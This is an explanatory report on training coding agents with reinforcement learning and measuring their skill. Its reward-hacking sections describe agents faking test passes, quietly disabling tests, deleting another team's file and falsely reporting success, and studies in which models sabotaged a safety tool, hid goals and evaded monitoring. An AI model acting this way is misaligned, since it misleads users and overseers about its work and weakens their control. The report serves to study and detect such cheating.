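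Suppose a model makes eight rollouts, each scored 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and two pass. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58, so the eight values sum to zero before rounding.

If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Training programs then set the advantage to zero instead of dividing zero by zero. The model learns nothing from that task, though the eight rollouts may have taken hours of computing.

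On hard tasks, all the rollouts in a group often end the same way. If each rollout passes with probability *q*, the probability of this in a group of *G* rollouts is *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that with eight rollouts, this probability is 43% when the model passes one time in ten and 66% when it passes one time in twenty. With 64 rollouts, the 66% falls to about 4%.

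NVIDIA's developers used groups of that size for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and their report describes the setup in unusual detail. Each adjustment of the model used 64 rollouts on each of 16 tasks, or 1,024 in total. The rollouts ran in an open-source harness called OpenHands, with a limit of 200 turns and a context window of 256,000 tokens. If every rollout reached the turn limit, a single adjustment would take more than 200,000 turns. Beforehand, the developers had an intermediate version of the model try every task 16 times, then removed the tasks it always passed and a random 90% of those it never passed.

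The published scores show little benefit from this effort. The model solved 49.8% of SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning on software tasks and 50.2% after all its training. Yang and colleagues list stronger reinforcement learning for agents as future work.

Some teams don't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing doubles the advantages when four of eight rollouts pass but triples them when only one passes, so it gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all rollouts end the same way. GLM-5's developers divide when they train on reasoning problems but only subtract the mean when they train on agent tasks. Ye and colleagues also leave out the division.

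### One reward after hundreds of steps

In the basic method, every step of a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent takes 199 sensible steps and then makes one bad edit, all 200 steps become less likely. Over many rollouts, the sensible steps should become more likely overall because they also appear in successful attempts, but successful attempts are rare on long tasks.

One remedy is partial credit. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data, set the reward to the share of hidden checks that the model's code passes. Code that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25. Code that breaks anything that used to work scores zero, so the model isn't rewarded for breaking old features to add new ones. With partial credit, the model can learn from better and worse attempts in a group even when none passes every check. Near misses were common on DeepSWE, a set of 113 requests for new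 features in real projects. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests. Training on 1,700 tasks raised its success rate there from 31% to 43%, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit.

The KAT-Coder team gives credit for individual steps. A second model, called a critic, estimates at each point how well the attempt is likely to end, and a step that raises this estimate gets a positive advantage. During training, the critic is also given the attempt's actual outcome and which tests passed. The coding model never gets this information, so it can't learn to depend on it. The team also gives failed attempts some reward for finding the right files, and deducts some for faults such as malformed tool requests.

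An agent that fails after two hours may have spent most of that time reading code and installing software, and a new attempt repeats all of it. To avoid this repetition, *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole disk and the agent's record after every turn. When the initial attempts fail, the same model reads the test results, picks a promising earlier point and writes a new next step. The attempt then continues from the saved state. A training group again has eight attempts, made up of two full attempts and three continuations of each.

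On three benchmarks, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with SPROUT scored on average 13.9 percentage points higher than one trained on the same tasks with ordinary GRPO, and each training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. Ordinary GRPO was a weak baseline, since it lowered the model's scores on two of the three benchmarks. But the SPROUT-trained model also scored higher than the original model on all three, by between 3.5 and 21.6 points.

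Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the saved time. In a separate test without training, another model solved 85.8% of DeepSWE with SPROUT's full method but only 49.6% when it resumed from the saved points without a suggested next step. During training, the program removes the analysis of the failure from the record, so the model must learn to make the better move without it.

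### Slow and faulty environments

Rollouts can take minutes or hours, so expensive processors sit idle if the training program waits for the slowest one. To avoid this, GLM-5's developers let one set of processors produce rollouts continuously while another set updates the model. A long rollout may then begin under one version of the model and end under a later one, so the program records the versions and discards rollouts that began too many versions ago.

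Faulty environments do more harm, because they can reward the wrong behaviour. If a fault in the test software turns one of the two passes among the eight rollouts into a failure, the mean drops to 0.125. The misgraded rollout then gets about −0.38 instead of +1.73, so training pushes the model away from a correct repair.

The KAT-Coder team had this problem on a large scale. Its training runs kept collapsing or improving very slowly, and for a long time the team blamed the learning method and adjusted its settings. When the team finally inspected a sample of early rollouts, it found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the environment. Disks had filled up to 95%, which slowed programs so much that they timed out. Wrong system settings had reversed the test verdict on 6–7% of samples. In the worst cases, a single fault left the model with empty results for about the next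 40 steps. After the team repaired the environment, the error rate fell below 2% and collapses became about ten times rarer.

Developers now expect some environments to fail and try to keep the affected rollouts out of training. GLM-5's program records why each rollout failed and excludes those where the environment crashed. If more than half of a group's rollouts are still valid, it repeats valid ones to replace those it excluded. Otherwise, it drops the group. This filtering doesn't catch cases where the environment works as designed but the tests accept bad code. Models can learn to exploit such tests, a behavior called reward hacking.

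### Dependence on one harness

A model trained in only one harness may learn that harness's conventions along with how to program. The KAT-Coder team describes three ways this happens. The model may get used to one format for tool requests and make errors in another. It may rely on the order in which the harness presents earlier steps. It may also depend on the harness for cues about when to reflect or stop, and plan badly without them. The team therefore trained in many harnesses, from a minimal one that keeps the whole record of earlier steps to commercial ones, such as Claude Code and Codex, which shorten and rearrange that record.

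A controlled study from September 2026 casts some doubt on how much this achieves. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected attempts at 183 tasks in four harnesses and trained a model on them, grouping the rewards either separately for each harness or together across all four. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated gains in the four training harnesses were 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst harnesses was much larger, at 7.13 points. Neither method produced a significant gain in a fifth harness that was not used in training.

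The eight-billion-parameter model was small, though, and solved only about 6% of the problems. It also learned from a fixed collection of old attempts, whereas in most reinforcement learning the model makes new attempts as it improves. Both would tend to make gains small in any harness. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a larger model in unmodified harnesses and reported gains of 5.8 to 9.4 points on the same benchmark under OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode.

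There is also evidence that training can carry over to a new harness. Mehta and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model in a harness with only a command line, and it improved in two harnesses it had never trained in. In one, its score on 89 command-line tasks rose from a published 67.4% to 82.0%. In the other, Claude Code, it completed 5 of 20 very long building tasks instead of 1, an encouraging result from a tiny sample. Large models may transfer better because they start with more general skill, but this is a guess, since no one has run Le and colleagues' controlled comparison on a model of that size.

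### Does training on checkable tasks help with other work?

Amodei expects varied checkable tasks to give models general skills, just as varied texts did in pretraining. His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned from a broad sample of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern with a rough estimate, although it hadn't been trained on that exact task. On this view, developers need many varied environments, but not one for every skill.

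Patel doubted this. One of his objections, which he associates with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was that companies now build environments to teach models to use particular products, such as Slack. If models could learn a new program on the job, as people do, he argued, companies would have little reason to build these. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling how much more data models need than people do, but guessed that it doesn't matter, because a trained model adapts well to whatever is in its context window. He said he could be wrong if models master everything a machine can check, and many of those skills carry over to other tasks, but not enough to cover them all.

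Patel added that even software engineering might not be fully checkable, since part of the job is writing documents about what to build and why. Amodei thought broader memos were part of running a company, but accepted that engineers write design documents.

The most direct public test gives each of them some support. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics problems with checkable answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On AlpacaEval 2, a conversation test in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons. The copy trained on mathematics won 29.9%, so a good deal of the benefit carried over to conversation, but the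 copy trained on conversation won 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, drawn from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

Skills carried over better from conversation to mathematics and programming. The copy trained on conversation did about as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, and nearly as well at programming. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise sound reasoning. Their models were small and answered in a single turn, so the results may not hold for large agents that work for hours. People's taste in conversation is also only one kind of quality that can't be checked, and judging it is very different from judging a plan for a mission to Mars.

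Developers don't seem to rely on carry-over alone. After training GLM-5 on reasoning and agent tasks, its developers added a stage for writing, conversation and other general work. In that stage, they used reward models to score answers and gave the model answers by human experts as examples of style. NVIDIA found that training a model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a 200-word limit, could make its answers less appealing to people. It moved that training to the start so that later stages could correct this.

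The evidence that skills carry over between tasks is stronger within software, and some of what the models learn looks like general working habits. After training on CodeMidas tasks, which all involve restoring a missing feature, a model also improved at repairing bugs, translating code and building whole programs. It made about 40 searches and file reads before its first edit, up from 27, and ran more varied checks afterwards. Mehta and colleagues took tasks that their model could solve only after training and compared its attempts from before and after. Before training, the model tended to miss a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break something that used to work, or rely on an unchecked assumption. After training it avoided these mistakes, although it seems to have had most of the necessary programming knowledge beforehand.

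Such habits would be useful in almost any job. The same group had earlier trained a model on long office tasks that involved no programming, and its score on a software benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. This is evidence that habits carry over between kinds of work, but the software benchmark had tests to score the model's work. It is hard to measure whether habits have carried over to work that nobody can score reliably, and Amodei's evidence that they have is not public.

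## Agents that pass the tests without doing the work

Users want a program that also works in cases nobody tested, and a passing test is only a proxy for that. Programs that pass the tests usually do work in other cases, but training rewards a model for passing. In reward hacking, the model finds a way to pass without doing the job.

Suppose the library needs a function that takes the number of days a book is late and returns the fine, at 20p a day. The engineer writes three tests, for books one, three and ten days late, with expected answers of 20p, 60p and 200p. A proper function multiplies the days by 20. A fake one just stores the answers to the three tests. Both pass every test, but the fake one gives an error for any other number of days, such as four.

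A training program that uses only test results gives both functions the same reward. It can also discourage honesty. Suppose a model tries a task eight times. In seven attempts it reports that it couldn't solve the task, and in one it cheats. The honest attempts score 0 and the cheat scores 1. Under the GRPO formula, the cheat gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest attempt about −0.38. When two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets only +1.73. Training therefore reinforces a cheat most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet do properly.

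### Failure, misreading and cheating

An agent can leave the late-fine bug in place without cheating. It may fail to find the cause and report that it couldn't fix the bug, which is an honest failure. If the complaint mentions a book due on 5 March, the agent may take it too literally, cancel fines for that date alone and say so. A reward-hacking agent has enough information to know that the engineer wants every borrower charged correctly, but it writes only enough code to pass the tests and reports the bug as fixed.

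An agent that takes its instructions too literally and one that cheats can write identical code, so evaluators read the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Because they can't observe intentions directly, they mostly rely on rules about conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines reward hacking as earning the reward without demonstrating the ability the task measures. Under its rules, an agent that searches for a published answer, finds nothing and then works out the solution has not cheated.

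Sometimes an agent's reasoning shows that it knew it was doing something wrong. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the AI research organization Transluce. In some, the agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable a test and then quietly did so. In another, it deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format and told the user the conversion was complete. Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions. Asking the agent afterwards is less reliable. All five models in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked about it, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

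### How often agents cheat

The widest recent comparison is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averaged those shares across scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the figures below.

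| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Large differences are more informative, and they occur even between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

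Gray Swan's measure of cheating is broad. It covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The measure counts this as cheating, though one could call it an over-literal reading of the request, since the deletion did free up space.

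Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and agents, uses a narrower measure, the share of all attempts that passed a benchmark but then lost their score because a reviewer found cheating. If an agent cheats in 30 of 100 attempts but passes in only 10 of those, its rate is 10%, whereas a measure like Gray Swan's would give 30%. An agent can therefore have a lower rate just because its cheating fails more often. Artificial Analysis also applies different checks to its two main coding benchmarks, and advises readers to compare rates only within each benchmark.

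Even a single set of runs can produce very different cheating rates, depending on whether cheated passes are counted as a share of all attempts or of all passes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, covers 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Cheated passes made up the difference, which was 15.4% of all attempts and 37.1% of all passes. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1% figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because the first is a share of all logs and the others are shares of successes, and because the models and detection methods differed.

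How often a model cheats also depends on the tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, and 13 models took them at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the 0% rate, but this shows only that it didn't take the shortcuts in that benchmark. Gray Swan's figures also don't show how often an agent will cheat at a particular company, where the work, instructions and opportunities are all different.

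### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats on a small coding task, such as calculating a library fine, is a nuisance, but Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, raised the possibility that learning to cheat at code also makes a model misaligned in other ways. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users don't want.

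The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it hints about how to manipulate rewards. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Measures of other misconduct rose at the same point, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes that misconduct. The model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to deceive, but when asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to break into Anthropic's servers and then told the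 user that it wanted to help people.

Anthropic first tried a standard remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the answers that people prefer. The model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so someone who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed worked much better. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. It greatly reduced the other misconduct, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. Their explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating when the instructions forbid it also reinforces disobedience and deceit, whereas a model that was allowed to cheat has broken no rule. Anthropic says it uses the method when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to notice.

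The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* interprets this result as a sign that the model infers from its training what role it is playing. On this view, the model can learn different things from the same act of cheating, depending on how the instructions describe it, and cheating doesn't directly damage the model's values.

The experiment is good evidence that cheating can lead to wider misalignment. Because it used hints, it is weak evidence of how often a model would discover cheating without help, or how far the effect would go in ordinary training. The remedies also may not remove the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide it behind contextual triggers, so that a model passes general tests and misbehaves only in certain situations. The model that behaved well only in conversation showed a similar pattern.

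### What later studies found

The basic effect has since appeared outside Anthropic. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) introduced a simple open-source environment that induces reward hacking and trained models in it, with four or five separate runs for each condition. Misalignment rose when the model learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting reduced it, as did making the environment robust against cheating.

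The same researchers tried to replace the permission with a belief by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on synthetic documents designed to inoculate it against the wider effects of cheating. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but its misalignment still rose when it learned to cheat. The documents could influence what the model learned when they introduced a new association, but they couldn't override an existing one. Inoculation prompting still worked on these models, so the wording present during the cheating seems to have more influence than what the model read beforehand.

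Cheating can also spread from minor matters to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 artificial tasks that vary in how much harm a cheat would do. A model fine-tuned to cheat on tasks where the harm would be minor then cheated far more often on tasks where it would be serious. Human reviewers judged that 88% of the tasks designed to allow cheating reliably worked as intended.

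In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment of its own, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand.

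This misalignment is narrower than in 2025, when the model sabotaged safety research and hid its goals. The later model seems to have learned to get the reward for the current task by almost any means. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model could get there, starting by exploiting one weak test and then developing a general habit of pursuing whatever it can get an evaluator to reward. The two experiments don't show why their results differed. A model that attacks computers to complete a task is dangerous even if it has no plans beyond that task.

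### What developers do about it

The most direct remedy is to improve the tests. Developers can cover more cases, keep the scoring out of the agent's reach and remove access to known answers. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis adopted a new version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with scoring programs that are harder to manipulate and that accept some correct solutions the old ones rejected. Such repairs can change results a great deal. Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of one model's successes on a public benchmark came from retrieving the known fix. But developers have to find each weakness before they can repair it, and one with 100,000 environments can't inspect them all by hand.

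Hidden tests check cases the agent can't see. If the library's engineer holds back a test for a book four days late, the fake function will fail it. But a genuine attempt with a bug may fail it too, so failing doesn't prove cheating, and an agent that copied a complete answer will pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems against human reviewers' judgments. A language model that reviewed the attempts was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

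Review by another model is therefore attractive, especially since it can cover far more runs than people could read, but it is less reliable when cases are ambiguous or cheating is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs, and the reviewer catches all 8 but wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. It then flags about 10 honest runs, so penalizing every flagged run in training would penalize more honest runs than cheating ones. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others. UK AISI likewise treats its rates as lower bounds.

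*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. The resulting count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but not for ones that nobody thought of. Training against any fixed reviewer is also risky, because the model and the reviewer can adapt to each other until the model conceals its cheating.

Developers and users can also change the instructions to discourage cheating. When Kouremetis told models to solve the tasks legitimately and then added explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest wording, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning.

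This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that warnings make matters worse, because Kouremetis warned finished models, whereas Anthropic gave the warnings during training, when the model was still being rewarded for cheating. A warning can restrain a finished model, but during training it makes each successful cheat practice at breaking rules. Permitting cheating during training limits the wider damage but gives the model no reason to stop cheating.

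Anthropic combines several of these methods and still misses problems. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, and hypothesized that updated training environments were the reason. But its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope, so the correct result is an honest report of failure.

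## How coding ability is measured and how far it has risen

A coding agent's test score can be misleading even without cheating. The tests may reject good solutions, or the model may have seen the answers in training. Both happened with SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that AI companies long used to report their progress in coding. Newer benchmarks define success in other ways and give conflicting estimates of how good the agents are.

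### How SWE-bench scores an agent

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns old bug reports into tasks with hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, the same way developers now build training environments. An agent's score is the share of tasks on which its repair passes every test.

Some of the original tasks were unfair because the bug report was vague or the tests accepted only one particular fix. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and this set became the industry's usual benchmark. Published scores may still cover slightly different sets of tasks. For example, the research organization Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems, according to its page on *SWE-bench Verified*.

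### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limits or faults in the tasks explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

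In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that was missing from the instructions. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the task described. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three bugs.

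About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. If all of them are impossible without inside knowledge, an agent that lacks it can score at most 83.6%, and the best agents were already close to that.

Some models had memorized details of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's published release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to try to get memorized answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Near the ceiling, a gain of a few points may therefore reflect only better recall, though this doesn't mean that most of the models' passes came from memory.

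OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the same thing happened faster. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the faults made tasks easier to pass. Engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass. If every broken task had been impossible, no agent could have scored above about 70% without cheating. Because the faults can raise or lower scores, nobody can correct the 80.3% by simple arithmetic.

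### What newer benchmarks count as success

Benchmark designers have since turned to new tasks, private code and stricter grading. Suppose an agent corrects the library's fines and writes a good new test, but causes reminder emails to go out a day late. Only some benchmarks would give the agent any credit.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's change. Cognition says more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. An agent earns points for each criterion it meets but scores zero if it fails one that the developers marked as blocking. Working reminder emails would probably be a blocking criterion, so the agent in the example would score zero. Some criteria cover work the request doesn't mention,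 such as fixing the same bug in a second place.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE.* Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, present 100 tasks from engineers in the freelance network Toptal. A typical request is 148 words long, while the expert's own solution changes 471 lines. The authors couldn't use bugs that someone had already fixed in public, and 76 of the tasks remain private. Each task has criteria with weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and the agent scores *c*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, on each:

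- score = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ in the ordinary case
- score = min(Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, *κ*) if the agent fails a must-pass criterion, where *κ* is a cap below 1
- score = 0 if it breaks an absolute rule, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched

If the fines carry a weight of 0.5, the reminders 0.3 and the new test 0.2, the agent in the example would score 0.7. If the reminders were a must-pass criterion, failing them could cap the agent's score at 0.6. If the agent had also deleted the failing reminder test, it could get zero.

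Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses code licensed from private companies, which models can't have found on the public internet. In one task, the agent has to repair an invoicing system so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points of the score.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete through a command line, and programs check whether the result meets a precise specification. One task is to write a replacement for part of a Python library that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. The instructions specify what to support, what to leave out and how the checks work. The programming is very hard, but the agent doesn't have to guess the requirements. Artificial Analysis' version, described in *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, has 66 tasks,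 and the company's version of FrontierCode 2.0 has 132.

The table gives the published scores for the three benchmarks closest to ordinary engineering work. A dash means the published table has no result for that model.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | ExpertCrowd-SWE | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 67.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 46.5% | 38.8% |
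| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 40.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | – | – |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 32.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 32.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | – | 18.8% |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable, largely because only ExpertCrowd-SWE gives credit to a change that fails an essential requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its attempts on ExpertCrowd-SWE, and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%.

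These benchmarks separate models that score about the same elsewhere. Opus 5.5, Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, the set of 113 feature requests, but their scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE span 35 points. Part of the reason is that Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final tasks for being difficult for current models. A score of 67.3% therefore doesn't mean that the agent can do two-thirds of an engineer's ordinary work.

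All these scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task.

### Consistency, cost and the harness

An average score doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between attempts. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on every task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but all five times on only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15. If only the best of the five attempts counted, Opus would score 80.9% and Astra 71.4%. An engineer who can run several attempts and recognise the good one would therefore do better with Opus, while one who needs a single attempt to be right might prefer Astra.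 Recognising the good one takes work, though, because users don't have the hidden tests or an expert's grading criteria.

Repeating the whole benchmark changes a model's average score by less than two points, but choosing different tasks of the same kind could change it by three to six. Given that variation, Opus's 3.6-point lead over Astra is not statistically significant. The researchers also discarded and repeated any attempt that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened to Opus 27 times. Counting those attempts as failures would lower Opus's score to roughly 64% and eliminate its lead.

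The uncertainty is much larger for Real-SWE, in which each model made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%) and GPT-6 Astra in 27 (33.8%). One more task would add eight attempts per model, which could reverse their order.

Agents also do very different amounts of work to reach similar scores. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Astra typically took 33 steps and 36 minutes, while Opus took 160 steps and 80 minutes. Opus took nearly five times as many steps but only about twice as long, so Astra's steps must have been longer on average. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how long an attempt takes. It is also a poor guide to success, because a model's attempts with more steps scored about the same as its other attempts.

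Artificial Analysis calculates cost from token prices, including the discount for text that the servers have already processed. This allows a fair comparison between models, but many people pay for a subscription instead, and the figure leaves out the cost of an engineer's time to supervise the agent and review its work. A company may therefore spend more overall on an attempt with a low token cost if it takes an hour to check rather than ten minutes.

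Every score also depends on the harness, as the SWE-agent experiments of 2024 showed. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran all their models on one platform, with the kind of tools each developer trains its models to use, but without commercial products such as Claude Code. Specific Labs instead ran most models in products made by the models' developers. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 17 points in the first study and lost to it by 5 in the second. The harness may explain the reversal, but so may the different tasks, or chance in a sample of ten. When a model refuses a task on safety grounds, some providers pass the work to another model, so part of a score occasionally belongs to that other model. Artificial Analysis publishes how often this happens.

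### METR's time horizon

A percentage tells little about progress once agents solve nearly every task in the set. METR instead estimates how long a task an agent can handle, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task, checks the passes for reward hacking, and fits a curve:

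P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is one half. The time horizon is therefore the task length at which the agent succeeds on half of its attempts.

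The longest horizon that METR has reported for a public model is 27 hours. With an illustrative *b* of 0.6, an agent with that horizon would succeed at a one-hour task about 94.5% of the time. The difference log₂ 27 − log₂ 1 is about 4.75, multiplying by 0.6 gives 2.85, and 1/(1 + exp(−2.85)) is about 0.945.

An engineer who wants a success rate of 80% has to give the agent much shorter tasks. At 80%, the odds are four to one, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by *b* = 0.6 gives 2.31, so *t* is 27/2^2.31, or about 5.4 hours. For 99%, the same calculation gives eight minutes. This last figure is extrapolated from the curve, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability.

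The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

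The people METR times are also new to the code. Someone who has maintained the library's website for years might find the late-fine bug in ten minutes, while a newcomer might need an hour. An agent that can do the newcomer's hour of work may therefore save the maintainer only ten minutes.

### How far the horizon has risen

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

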